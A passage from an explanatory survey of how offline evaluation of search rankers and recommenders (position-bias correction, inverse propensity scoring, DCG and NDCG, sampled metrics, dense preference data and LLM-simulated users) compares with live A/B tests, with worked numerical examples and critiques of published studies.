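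For example, an old ranker might use delivery times that the new model doesn't have. It puts products with fast delivery first, and these get 25% more clicks than the new model would predict from their other features. If people look at the second position half as often as the first, position alone would give products in first place twice as many clicks as comparable products in second place, but in the click data they get 2.5 times as many. The new model attributes the whole difference to position, so it weights each click in second place by 2.5 instead of 2. It then overrates products that the old ranker rightly put lower because they take longer to deliver.

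Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested this on a million simulated searches, based on data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. When the model matched the simulated behaviour, even the best logging policy did not distort its estimates. When they gave the policy 136 features and the model only 100, the estimates of position bias were wrong, and more so the less the policy randomised. They could reduce the error by giving more weight to items in places where the policy rarely put them. This did nothing when the policy always showed the same order, and it never removed the error that came from the missing features. (Reweighting can also serve to estimate how a whole new ranker would perform, which the next section covers.)

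### Does correction help in practice?

Researchers have mostly tested corrections for position bias on simulated clicks, which follow whatever model of behaviour the researcher chose. In 2022 Baidu's researchers released a rare dataset of real clicks, with more than 1.2 billion searches and expert relevance grades for about 7,000 queries. They tried four corrections, and overall none did significantly better than training on raw clicks.

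Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had two reasons to doubt that result. A random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than all of the original models, and the original team had taken its position bias figures from a software library instead of estimating them for Baidu. Hager and colleagues therefore trained new models on 1.8 million of the searches. They estimated how likely users were to look at each position in four ways, three based on natural variation and one on a fitted model, and all four showed a strong bias towards the top.

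The table gives part of their results, for models that all used the same description of each document.

| Ranking method | DCG@10 by expert grades | Error in predicting clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 | 0.944 |
| Raw clicks, learning from one result at a time | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| The same, with a two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| The same, with weighted clicks | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Raw clicks, learning from whole lists | 7.84 | – |
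| The same, with weighted clicks | 7.89 | – |
| Raw clicks, learning from pairs of results | 8.23 | – |
| BM25, with no training on clicks | 9.54 | – |

Both corrections in the upper half of the table improved click prediction, but one slightly raised the score based on expert grades and the other lowered it. This can happen because a model that accounts for position can predict that few people will click the eighth result without any better estimate of whether that result is good. The training method mattered much more than correction, with a difference of almost 0.7 between learning from single results and learning from pairs.

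Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch, one for each method. Among the models that learned from single results, the two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but weighting the clicks lowered it to 6.30. The highest score of the six, 8.48, came from a model that learned from whole lists of raw clicks. Because they trained only one model per method, some of these differences may be due to chance.

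The last row is the most surprising. BM25, a 1990s formula that scores a document by how well its words match the query, beat every model trained on clicks, including some that received the BM25 score as an input. This suggests that position bias was not the main obstacle. The training data contained only results that had reached Baidu's first page, while the experts had graded documents sampled from the top 1,000. A model trained only on first-page results has little chance to learn to reject documents that hardly match the query, which BM25 does well. Only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Experts and users may also want different things, because a user's search can depend on earlier searches and personal circumstances that an expert doesn't see.

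The Baidu study is therefore good evidence that better click prediction does not always produce rankings that experts judge to be better. It is weaker evidence that correcting for position bias doesn't help users, because nobody showed them these rankings. Newer methods have the same limitation. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025), for instance, trains on about 485,000 Baidu searches and again tests against the expert grades. Amazon's position-corrected labels matched live results less well than raw purchases did, but the correction also changed how much each search counted. A fairer test would train two rankers on the same clicks, one with correction and one without, and compare them in an A/B test.

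## Estimating live results from logged data

Besides correcting clicks for position, weighting can be used for off-policy evaluation, which uses one system's logs to estimate the clicks, sales or other live results that a different system would have produced. The aim is to estimate the result of an A/B test without showing the new system to anyone.

The basic method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), where an item's propensity is the probability that the logging policy would show it. Suppose a website recommends one article per visit and chooses partly at random. Over 1,000 visits, the old system showed article X 100 times, which brought 10 clicks, and article Y 900 times, which brought 45. That is 0.055 clicks per visit. A new system would show X on 90% of visits and Y on 10%. IPS gives each click a weight:

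weight = chance that the new system shows the item / chance that the old system shows it

A click on X gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a click on Y gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Dividing the weighted clicks by the number of visits gives (10 × 9 + 45 × 0.11)/1,000 = 0.095 clicks per visit for the new system, compared with 0.055 for the current one.

If the probabilities are correct, this estimate is right on average. But it depends almost entirely on ten clicks, and its standard error is about 0.028. A live trial of the new system on 1,000 visits would have a standard error of about 0.009, so the estimate from the log is only as precise here as a live trial of roughly 110 visits.

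### What breaks the estimate

IPS works only if the old system had some chance of showing each item that the new one would show. If the new system would recommend article Z, which the old one never showed, the log contains no clicks on Z to weight, so IPS in effect counts every showing of Z as a failure. Many recommenders always show whatever scores highest, so each item's probability of being shown is either 0 or 1. Weighting then has no practical value, as Jeunen (2019) points out in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*. Adding some randomness to what the old system shows solves this, but makes its recommendations somewhat worse for users.

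Items that the old system rarely showed are nearly as troublesome. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, give the example of a playlist that the old system shows with probability 0.001 and the new one with probability 0.5. Each person in the logged data who played it counts as 500 people, so a handful of them can determine the estimate.

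This problem is far worse for lists. There are 1.86 million ways to choose and order five items out of 20, so almost every list is rare in the log or absent from it. Analysts can limit the comparison to the top few results, or assume that people's response to one item doesn't depend on the others, but both shortcuts add errors.

The old system may also have based its choices on information that the log doesn't contain. Suppose it showed a restaurant mostly to people nearby, but the log records only how often it showed the restaurant overall. People nearby click more often, so the estimate will be too high for a new system that shows the restaurant to everyone. Li, Kim and Zitouni (2015), in *Toward Predicting the Outcome of an A/B Experiment for Search Relevance*, probably had this problem in web search. For local searches, their predicted success rates correlated with the actual ones at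 only 0.34, compared with 0.93 for all searches.

### Clipping, normalising and modelling

The simplest way to reduce the noise is clipping, which sets a maximum weight. With a maximum of 5, the estimate for the new system above becomes (10 × 5 + 45 × 0.11)/1,000 = 0.055. The standard error falls from 0.028 to 0.016, but the estimate no longer shows any improvement. Clipping can only lower an estimate of clicks, and it mostly reduces the weight of clicks on items that the new system would show much more often than the old one, so it is biased against systems that differ from the old one.

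Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. Suppose that, by luck, the old system had shown X on 120 of the 1,000 visits. The plain IPS estimate would rise to 0.113, even though the click rates were the same as before. The weights would add up to about 1,178, and dividing by this sum gives 0.096. Normalising also corrects much of the error from clipping. In the original example, with a maximum weight of 5, the weights add up to 600, and the estimate is 55/600 = 0.092. This correction introduces a new bias, because it assumes that the visits with clipped weights would bring about as many clicks as the rest.

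A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses IPS only to correct their errors:

estimate = predicted clicks per visit for the new system + average of weight × (actual clicks − predicted clicks)

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's predictions and corrects them with logged clicks. Suppose a model predicts click rates of 0.08 for X and 0.05 for Y, and the new system would show X 90% of the time and Y 10%. The predicted click rate for the new system is then 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.077. In 1,000 logged impressions, the old system showed X 100 times and got 10 clicks instead of the predicted 8, while Y's clicks matched the prediction. The new system would show X nine times as often, so the two additional clicks each get a weight of 9. This adds 2 × 9 / 1,000 = 0.018 and raises the estimate to 0.095. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate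 is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities of showing each item are right.

This method reduces noise only when the model can predict individual outcomes. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues explain in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) that it hardly helps with online advertisements, which get roughly one click per 1,000 showings. Even a perfect model predicts 0.001 each time, while the actual outcome is 0 or 1. In the example with two articles, knowing the exact click rates would reduce the standard error only from 0.028 to 0.027.

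### Estimates compared with A/B tests

Li and colleagues at Microsoft tested off-policy evaluation on a year of logs from a major search engine. The engine did not randomise its results, but it was updated so often that the same query returned different pages at different times. The researchers treated the share of times each page was shown for a query as its probability of being shown, and used the first six months of logs to predict the results of rankers tested later. The full set of 190 rankers came from 44 experiments.

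When two pages had to match in all the top eight results, predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of about −0.3. Requiring only the top three to match gave ten times as many usable records and raised the correlation to about 0.6. With this looser rule, Li and colleagues correctly predicted in 58.5% of cases whether a new ranker would win, lose or tie. That beats random guessing (33%), but about 60% of the tests ended in a tie, so always predicting a tie would have been slightly more accurate.

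The predictions were still useful for rejecting candidates. Only about one in 20 of the rankers predicted to lose actually won, though the method identified barely a third of those that lost. When it was wrong, it mostly overestimated how well a ranker would do. Li and colleagues link this to pages missing from the old logs, a problem that was more common for new rankers.

At Criteo, an advertising company, Gilotte and colleagues compared four estimators with the results of 39 A/B tests. Plain IPS was too noisy to support any decision. Clipping alone offered no good compromise between noise and bias. They chose a maximum weight of 100, but in one test, detecting a 1% improvement would have required a maximum below 100 to control the noise and above 10²³ to guarantee a small bias.

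| Estimator | Correlation with A/B result | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 64% |
| Clipped and normalised | 0.24 | 33% |
| The same, normalised within groups of similar visits | 0.36 | 28% |
| The same, normalised for each visit | 0.49 | 16% |

Gilotte and colleagues use an invented shop to show why normalising the estimate over all visitors together can favour the wrong system. Registered customers make up 10% of visitors and are worth 10 each under the old system and 12 under the new one. Everyone else is worth 1 under both. The new system is better, averaging 2.1 per visitor against 1.9. But it changes the recommendations only for registered customers, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The normalised estimate is (0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1)/(0.07 + 0.9) = 1.8, which wrongly puts the new system below the old one. Normalising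 each group separately gives the correct 2.1.

Even the best estimator at Criteo could help choose which changes to test live, but could not replace the live tests. Only 56% of the changes it predicted would succeed actually did. But it missed few real improvements, which is arguably more important when screening changes, since a false positive wastes only one A/B test.

Spotify had an easier problem, with only about 200 playlists to choose from, plus those a user had recently played. Gruson and colleagues ranked 12 recommenders by how often people who saw a playlist played at least 30 seconds of a track, and compared the offline order with the order in A/B tests. With weights capped at 100 and not normalised, Kendall's tau was 0.33. The recommender that ranked first offline was fourth-worst in the A/B tests, although most of the offline differences were statistically significant. With normalised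 weights capped at 100,000, tau was 0.64, so 54 of the 66 pairs of recommenders were in the right order, and the two that did best in the A/B tests also ranked in the top two offline.

This is good evidence that off-policy evaluation can choose candidates for live tests, but the 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because Gruson and colleagues picked the best of several methods after seeing the A/B results. The offline estimates were also far off on the size of the gains, putting the offline winner 168% above the baseline when its live gain was 49%. Showing playlists in random order removes most of the need for weighting, but Spotify had only 6,285 such sessions, and tau on those was 0.39.

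### When DCG estimates live clicks

DCG can itself be an off-policy estimate of live clicks, as Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) showed in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*. A new ranker that moves an item changes how many people see it, so each click gets the weight

weight = chance that people look at the new position / chance that people look at the old position

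The total is right on average if the examination model from the previous section holds and three further conditions are met:

- What people do in one session doesn't depend on the rankings in other sessions.
- Their response to an item doesn't depend on the other items in the list.
- The old system gave some exposure to every item that the new one would show.

Ordinary DCG also treats the discount, 1/log₂(*i* + 1), as the chance that people look at position *i*. In the earlier example with items A and B, DCG from corrected clicks was 0.59 for the new order, while the live result would be 0.55 clicks per search. The discount for the second position is 0.63, but 50% of people in the example look there. Using 0.5 as the discount gives exactly 0.55.

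Dividing DCG by the ideal DCG to get NDCG can undo this agreement with live clicks. The two metrics put two systems in the same order on a single query, but their averages over queries or users can put them in opposite orders. Suppose everyone looks at the first position and half look at the second. Two systems each rank two items for a frequent user and an occasional user.

| | System A | System B |
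|---|---|---|
| Frequent user: appeal of items, in order | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Frequent user: DCG | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Occasional user: appeal of items, in order | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Occasional user: DCG | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average DCG (clicks per visit) | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| NDCG for the two users | 0.8 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Average NDCG | 0.90 | 0.75 |

System B would get 17% more clicks, yet A has the higher NDCG. NDCG gives both users equal weight, so losing half of the occasional user's few clicks lowers the score more than losing a fifth of the frequent user's many. Equal weighting may suit a company that wants to serve everyone equally well, but it is wrong for predicting total clicks. Dividing the total DCG by the total ideal DCG would keep B ahead of A.

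The reversal can happen but isn't typical, since forms of NDCG picked the live winner in 94% of Amazon's comparisons. Jeunen and colleagues also tested both metrics on a short-video platform, over a week of a live test with more than 40 million users. The new system's DCG on the main feed had a correlation of 0.91 with daily explicit responses such as likes, while its NDCG had a correlation of −0.80. For implicit responses such as watching a video to the end, DCG's correlation was only 0.17. One likely reason is that clicking on a video took people out of the main feed, so their response to one video affected whether they saw the next.

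These correlations measure how well a metric tracks daily changes in results, not how well it chooses between systems. Jeunen and colleagues also compared a new system with the old one on five days and four kinds of response, and DCG and NDCG both identified the better system in all 20 comparisons. But the new system was better each time, so a metric that always favoured new systems would also have scored 20 out of 20.

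### When the A/B test picks the wrong system

All these comparisons treat the A/B result as the truth, but A/B tests can also be wrong. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated A/B tests with data from the video app Kuaishou. For almost every video, the data record how much each user watched, so the researchers knew which of two algorithms was better. In 10,000 trials with two fairly similar algorithms, the A/B test picked the worse one 27.5% of the time. IPS, using data from only one of the algorithms, picked the worse one 9.1% of the time, even though its estimate for the other algorithm was noisier than the A/B test's.

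The explanation lies in the formula for the variance of a difference between two estimates:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the errors in the two estimates move together. It is zero in an A/B test because the estimates come from different people. IPS computes both estimates from the same log, so extra keen viewers in that log raise both and barely change the difference between them, much as in interleaving.

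For example, suppose two algorithms' A/B estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 = 2. If the two offline estimates each have a standard deviation of 2 but a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is only 4 + 4 − 2 × 3.6 = 0.8. When the better algorithm is truly ahead by 1, the A/B test picks the wrong one about 24% of the time and the offline method about 13%.

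These results don't show that companies should replace A/B tests with IPS, because the simulation was close to ideal for IPS. It recommended one video at a time, with known probabilities and no unrecorded reasons for showing a video. IPS's advantage also disappears when the algorithms differ greatly, because the weights become extremely large. When Konishi and colleagues varied the sample size, they used 50 to 500 observations, far fewer than a typical company test. But companies look for much smaller effects, so a test with millions of users can be just as uncertain.

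Their own remedy keeps the A/B test and changes the calculation. They compare each algorithm with an imaginary one between the two, using that algorithm's own data, and add up the two differences. In the final formula, each outcome gets the weight

weight = (chance that A shows the item − chance that B shows it) / (chance that A shows it + chance that B shows it)

This method gives zero weight to any item that both algorithms show equally often, because clicks on it add noise without helping to tell the algorithms apart. In one simulation, the method needed 100 to 200 observations to reduce wrong choices to 5%, while the ordinary A/B calculation needed 350 to 400.

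*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that a closely related weighting never has more variance than the ordinary calculation. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) also reports large reductions in error when the two systems are similar. This kind of weighting can miss effects that don't come from the choice of items. If a new model slows the site, as in Booking.com's experiments, there is evidence of the harm even in visits where both systems show the same item, but the weighting discards it by giving those visits a weight of zero.

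### Test groups that learn from each other

An A/B test can be misleading when both systems keep learning from the same pool of data, and more data or better weighting can't fix that. A company wants to know how results would differ if everyone used the new system instead of the old one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that recommends more recently published content. Its users' clicks show which new items are good, and the old algorithm trains on those clicks too, which it couldn't do if everyone used the old system.

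Suppose the old algorithm on its own would get 10 clicks per 100 visits and the new one 12. If data from the new algorithm raises the old one's rate to 11.5 during the test, the measured gain is 0.5 instead of 2. An offline method that correctly predicted a gain of 2 would appear to have failed. The test can also overstate the gain, if the new algorithm does well only because the old one supplies data that won't be available after launch.

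In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when algorithms in an A/B test learn from each other's data. They simulated 100 users and 1,000 items that became available gradually. In the worst cases, sharing data made an algorithm's success rate look almost ten times as high as it would have been alone. The bias usually shrank as a larger share of users received the algorithm, which suggests that algorithms with few users were benefiting from the other group's exploration.

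Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test, in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. In the countries without the change, users watched more of the recent content during the test if their country's tastes were closer to those in the treated countries. This fits the explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that a correlation between countries is not rigorous proof.

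Each way of separating the groups has a drawback. A company can train each algorithm only on its own group's data, but both then learn from less data than they would after a launch, which may hurt one more than the other. It can also divide the items between the groups, which leaves each algorithm with fewer items to recommend. Assigning whole countries or other clusters of similar users to each group avoids both problems, but some data still leak between clusters, and the results are less precise. In the simulation, dividing both users and items removed the most bias and clustering removed the least, though the ranking depended on the algorithms and on users' tastes.

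## Evaluation with near-complete preference data and simulated users

Exposure bias distorts offline data because users can respond only to items the system showed them. An ordinary offline test counts recommending an unclicked film as a mistake, whether the person dislikes the film or has never come across it. Weighting can correct for items the old system rarely showed, but it can't recover reactions to items that were never shown.

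These gaps would do little harm to comparisons if they were random. Suppose someone would enjoy 100 comedies and 100 documentaries, and the log records a random tenth of them, ten of each. A comedy recommender and an equally good documentary recommender would both score too low, but they would tie. If the old system mostly showed comedies, the log might instead contain 18 comedies and two documentaries. The comedy recommender would then find about nine times as many recorded favourites, and more data from the same system would not change that. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

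Researchers can check how much this matters by collecting people's reactions to nearly every item, including those they would probably never have come across.

### Ordinary tests checked against fuller data

*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) reports this check on two datasets. Each has a large, sparse part that resembles an ordinary log and a small, dense part in which people reacted to far more items than usual.

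| | MovieLens | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Films | Short videos |
| Sparse part | About 31.7 million ratings | 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with data on 16.3% of the combinations |
| Dense part | 51 users' interest in seeing films suggested by several recommenders | 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, with data on 99.6% of the combinations |
| Recommenders compared | 97 | 123 |

Parajuli and colleagues tested 45 versions of 14 recommendation methods, including some versions several times with different training data. They tested each recommender in two ways, scoring both with NDCG. For the ordinary test, they hid part of the sparse data and measured how well the recommender ranked the hidden items. For the dense test, they trained it on all the sparse data and scored its rankings against the dense reactions. They then compared the two resulting orders of recommenders using Kendall's tau,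 which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They also varied the ordinary test in 27 ways, changing the length of the list, the definition of a relevant item and the set of items to rank.

On MovieLens, the highest tau was 0.43, so the two tests agreed on about seven pairs in ten. This was for lists of 100 films, where the dense test counted a film as relevant if the person was very interested in seeing it. For lists of ten, which are closer to what a user would look at, the highest tau was 0.29, or agreement on a little under two-thirds of pairs. Both figures come from the best of the 27 designs, and a researcher without dense data would not know which design that was.

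On KuaiRec, tau was negative under every design, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the tests disagreed on the order of about four pairs in five, so reversing the ordinary ranking would have made it more accurate.

The ordinary test was least accurate for recommenders that predict ratings. On the dense MovieLens data, a version of BiasedSVD, which predicts how highly a person would rate each film, ranked first with an NDCG of 0.32. The best version of fsSLIM, which learns from which films people have rated but not from the ratings themselves, scored 0.24. In the ordinary test that agreed best with this dense ranking, fsSLIM came first and BiasedSVD 40th. BiasedSVD also ranked first on the dense KuaiRec data, with an NDCG of 0.67, but scored almost zero in the ordinary test.

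A likely explanation is that an ordinary test rewards a recommender for predicting which items a person came across. A method that predicts ratings may put an obscure video first because the few people who saw it watched it twice. The video may be an excellent suggestion, but it will rarely be among the hidden items. Parajuli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers suggest that several features of KuaiRec may have contributed to the reversal. Its feedback is the watch ratio, the time a video played divided by its length, which some methods treated as a rating. Someone may let a dull video run to the end, so watch ratios show preference less clearly than star ratings. The data were also not in time order, so the researchers had to hide random interactions instead of the latest ones. MovieLens may have made the ordinary test look too good, because its dense part covers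 only films that some recommender had suggested, and these tend to be popular.

The MovieLens result also depends on the tastes of just 51 active users, and many of the 97 recommenders are close variants of one another. The study is good evidence that an ordinary offline test can rank recommenders badly, but two datasets are too few to show how often this happens. Dense feedback also differs from the result of a live test. It records what people want to see or how long they watch, but a recommendation adds nothing if they would have found the item anyway.

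### Training on the future

Researchers often hide interactions at random, as in the KuaiRec test. Mancino and colleagues examined 517 papers and found random splits in 57% of the 1,497 combinations of a paper and a dataset. Random splits allow data leakage, in which the model trains on events later than the one it has to predict. Target avoided this error by splitting its records by date.

Leakage generally raises scores, but it distorts a comparison only if some recommenders gain more than others. Suppose a shop's log runs to December, and the test hides a phone case that a customer bought in March. If the log shows that most owners of that phone bought the same case after March, a method that learns from other customers' purchases would gain a lot, while one that matches product descriptions would gain little.

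Another 14.5% of the combinations hid each user's latest interaction, which does not fully solve the problem. If this customer bought nothing after March, the phone case is the hidden purchase, but the training data may still include other people's purchases up to December. A single cut-off date for everyone, as at Target, is safer. Even then, leakage can occur during data preparation, for example if researchers count how popular each item is over the whole log before splitting it.

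Mancino and colleagues accept random splits for some purposes, such as filling in missing ratings in a fixed table. It is a mistake to read the resulting score as a forecast of what people will do next. Splits by time have become more common since about 2016, though partly because more of the later papers study sequences of clicks, where such splits are standard.

### Ranking against a small random sample

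To save computing time, researchers often rank the hidden item against a small random sample of other items, which makes the test much easier. Suppose a recommender ranks the hidden item 100th out of 10,000. There are 99 items above it, so a random sample of 100 of the other 9,999 items contains on average 100 × 99/9,999 ≈ 1 of them. The hidden item then has an expected rank of about 2 and almost certainly counts as a top-10 hit, although a user who looked at the recommender's top ten items would not see it.

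Sampling can also reverse the order of two recommenders.

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right item among 10,000 | 1st for 40% of users, 5,000th for the rest | 300th for everyone |
| Top-10 hits, all items ranked | 40% | 0% |
| Top-10 hits, 100 random rivals | 40% | Almost 100% |

B is useless to anyone who looks at only ten items, but it easily wins the sampled test. When an item is ranked against 100 sampled items, it makes the top ten if it is roughly in the top 1,000 of the full ranking.

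Krichene and Rendle concluded in 2020 that evaluating on a sample of items introduces bias, because the results differed significantly from those for the full set. Parajuli and colleagues object that this comparison assumes the full-set results are correct. If the log itself is biased, sampling might offset part of that bias and give more accurate results.

Suppose a recommender puts 50 films that a person would love but has never seen above the hidden film. If the test ranks all 10,000 films, the hidden one comes 51st and the test records a failure. If the test ranks it against only 1,000 films chosen at random, about five of the 50 remain, so the hidden film comes about sixth and counts as a hit. The weakness of this argument is that the sampled test would be just as lenient if the 50 films were terrible. Sampling popular films more often may help, because the person is more likely to have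 come across them and passed them over.

The dense MovieLens data allow a test of both positions. The table gives tau between the ordinary and dense tests for three candidate sets, with the other settings unchanged.

| Films ranked in the ordinary test | Tau, top 10 in the dense test | Tau, top 100 in the dense test |
|---|---|---|
| All unseen films | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 random films | 0.23 | 0.36 |
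| 1,000 random films, popular ones more likely | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Uniform sampling did worse than ranking everything in both columns, which supports Krichene and Rendle. Sampling that favoured popular films gave the highest tau for short lists, but its lead of 0.03 is far smaller than the margin of error, and it did much worse for long lists. On KuaiRec, the choice of candidates made little difference. Ranking all items is therefore still the better default, especially since these samples were ten times larger than the 100 rivals in the example above.

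### Simulated worlds and feedback loops

In a simulation, the researcher sets every user's tastes, so no preferences are missing. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds, most of which had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. One recommender chose at random, and another knew the true ratings. In the larger worlds, each recommender started with 100,000 ratings, which the researchers used to compute its offline scores. It then made recommendations in rounds and retrained on the new ratings after each round, until it had 200,000 ratings. The live result was the average rating of the items it recommended.

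Offline scores tracked live results in all six worlds, but above a certain NDCG, further improvements raised the average rating very little. This is expected when a recommender already finds items that users rate near the maximum.

The exceptions show what an offline score can miss. AutoRec, a neural network, barely beat random choice in the first round, but it soon matched the best recommenders once it could train on reactions to its own recommendations. Another exception came from a world in which recommendations changed users' tastes. Each time a user received an item on some topic, the simulation updated the user's liking for every topic:

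- liking for the recommended topic: old value + *a*
- liking for each of the other topics: old value − *a*/(*K* − 1)

Here *a* is a fixed step and *K* is the number of topics. Recommending the most popular items scored about as badly offline as random choice, but its live ratings rose steadily. By the end, users' average liking for two topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 out of 5. In a matching simulation where tastes stayed fixed, the same recommender did no better than random choice. It is debatable whether the rise counts as success, because the recommender changed what users liked instead of finding what they already liked.

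These simulations are an unusually favourable test of offline metrics, because Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings at random from all combinations of users and items, which removed exposure bias. Their results therefore don't contradict the reversal on KuaiRec, since offline scores may work well on unbiased data and still fail on the logs that companies have.

In a real service, exposure bias can grow through a feedback loop, in which a system shapes the data that later train and test it. Suppose visitors to a music site like two songs equally, but by chance song A has 11 plays and song B has 9. The site recommends A to the next 100 visitors because it has more plays, and half of them play it. A now has 61 plays and B still has 9. If an offline test hides one of these plays at random and checks whether a recommender can predict the song, one that always suggests A is right 87%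 of the time and one that always suggests B is right 13% of the time, even though they would perform equally well in a live test.

Krauth and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation by Chaney and others in which recommenders made users' behaviour more alike. Their own work suggests that such feedback loops can change which method is best. When two of the strongest methods started with only 1,000 ratings, the one that learned faster at first ended up behind the other. Showing some items at random, a common remedy, helped the method that fell behind but not the other. This was a single run in one simulated world, so the details may not hold elsewhere.

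### Simulated users built on language models

The users in these simulations follow a few simple equations. Researchers have recently tried to make simulated users more realistic by having language models play customers, and some have compared the results with real A/B tests.

Two of these projects, both from Woven by Toyota, concern recommenders. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) each used 55 past A/B tests of food recommendations, apparently the same ones. The later simulator, ContextSim, creates an agent for each user in a past test, based on that person's earlier behaviour. It also invents daily routines for the agents, so that an agent may look for food when hungry or short of time. Its predictions of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the real results than those of earlier simulators, including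 SimUSER.

The researchers then used different methods to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio, one of their measures of engagement, was 0.521 with the original settings, 0.535 with the settings that had the best NDCG, 0.561 with those chosen using SimUSER and 0.589 with those chosen using ContextSim. If this result is confirmed, simulated users would be a much better guide than NDCG. But the developers of the simulators ran the comparison on private data, and the two papers are not independent, so other companies need to repeat it.

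Other projects have tried to predict the results of tests of advertisements and page designs, which is probably easier than predicting reactions to a different list for every user. Most report that their simulations predict the direction of the effect correctly about 70% to 80% of the time. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, explain why such a figure can mean little. Their simulations of 67 past marketing tests at Amazon, with 1,000 agents per test, got the direction right in 70% of cases. Always guessing that the new version would win would have been right in 57% of cases, and the effects were so small and noisy that repeating a real test would give the same direction only 69% of the time.

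Taken alone, 70% could mean that the simulation was as informative as a second live test. Hut and Masoero don't draw that conclusion, because the standard error was six percentage points and the simulation tended to predict gains, which most of the real tests also showed. They also used a score that takes confidence into account:

sign overlap = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is the probability that the effect was positive given the real data, and *q* is the probability according to the simulation. If *p* is 0.6, a *q* of 0.95 scores 0.65, while an uninformative *q* of 0.5 scores 0.9. The simulation averaged 0.70 over all the tests, lower than the 0.75 that always answering 0.5 would have scored.

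The simulated effects were also several times too large. Hut and Masoero corrected this by comparing the agents with the same customers' behaviour before each test, which reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. However, the correction works largely by shrinking the predictions. When most true effects are close to zero, predicting no effect would also give a small error, so the smaller error doesn't show that the simulation can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

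The choice of tests affects these success rates. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli et al., 2026) started with more than 90 tests and dropped those with unclear results, which left 20 on clicks and 20 on subscriptions. Its best method was right for 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. Dropping unclear results is a reasonable way to check whether a simulation has any skill, but a company can't know in advance which of its tests will have a clear winner.

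How the researchers questioned the agents mattered even more. When each agent saw the two versions separately, accuracy on clicks was 40%, worse than chance. It rose to 75% when agents saw both versions together and rated each from 1 to 10, although real customers see only one version. Benomar and colleagues chose this format because it did best of four on the same 20 tests, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

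*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) had agents browse working copies of 20 Shopify shops from before and after a redesign. The agents correctly predicted whether real shoppers would add products to their carts more or less often for 69% of the shops, and the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of 0.64. When the agents could not remember their earlier steps, they often repeated them, and accuracy fell to 55%. With only 20 shops, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 70% runs from about 48% to 85%. The real changes were also measured by comparing each shop before and after its redesign, without randomly assigning customers to the two versions. Castelo and colleagues excluded shops where promotions or price changes might explain the difference, but they can't have ruled out every other cause.

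A single correct prediction is even weaker evidence, because a random guess would pick the better of two versions half the time. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) simulated an Amazon test of a shorter list of search filters. Of 500 agents shown the shorter list, 414 bought something, compared with 403 of 500 shown the full list. A live test on two million people also favored the shorter list. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the agent groups statistically significant, but a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.37.

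Even a simulation that matches some past tests may do so for the wrong reasons. Developers usually give each simulated user a set of preferences and a separate trait that controls how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that this browsing trait also changes what the simulated users like, which distorts their satisfaction scores. A developer who makes them browse longer to match real sessions may therefore change which recommender seems to satisfy them most.

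## Long-running experiments and short-term proxies

A/B tests usually run for only a week or two, but companies want changes that still help months later, after people have got used to them. Even an accurate test can show a real gain that soon fades or miss a harm that is only beginning, and occasionally the version that is worse in the long run wins.

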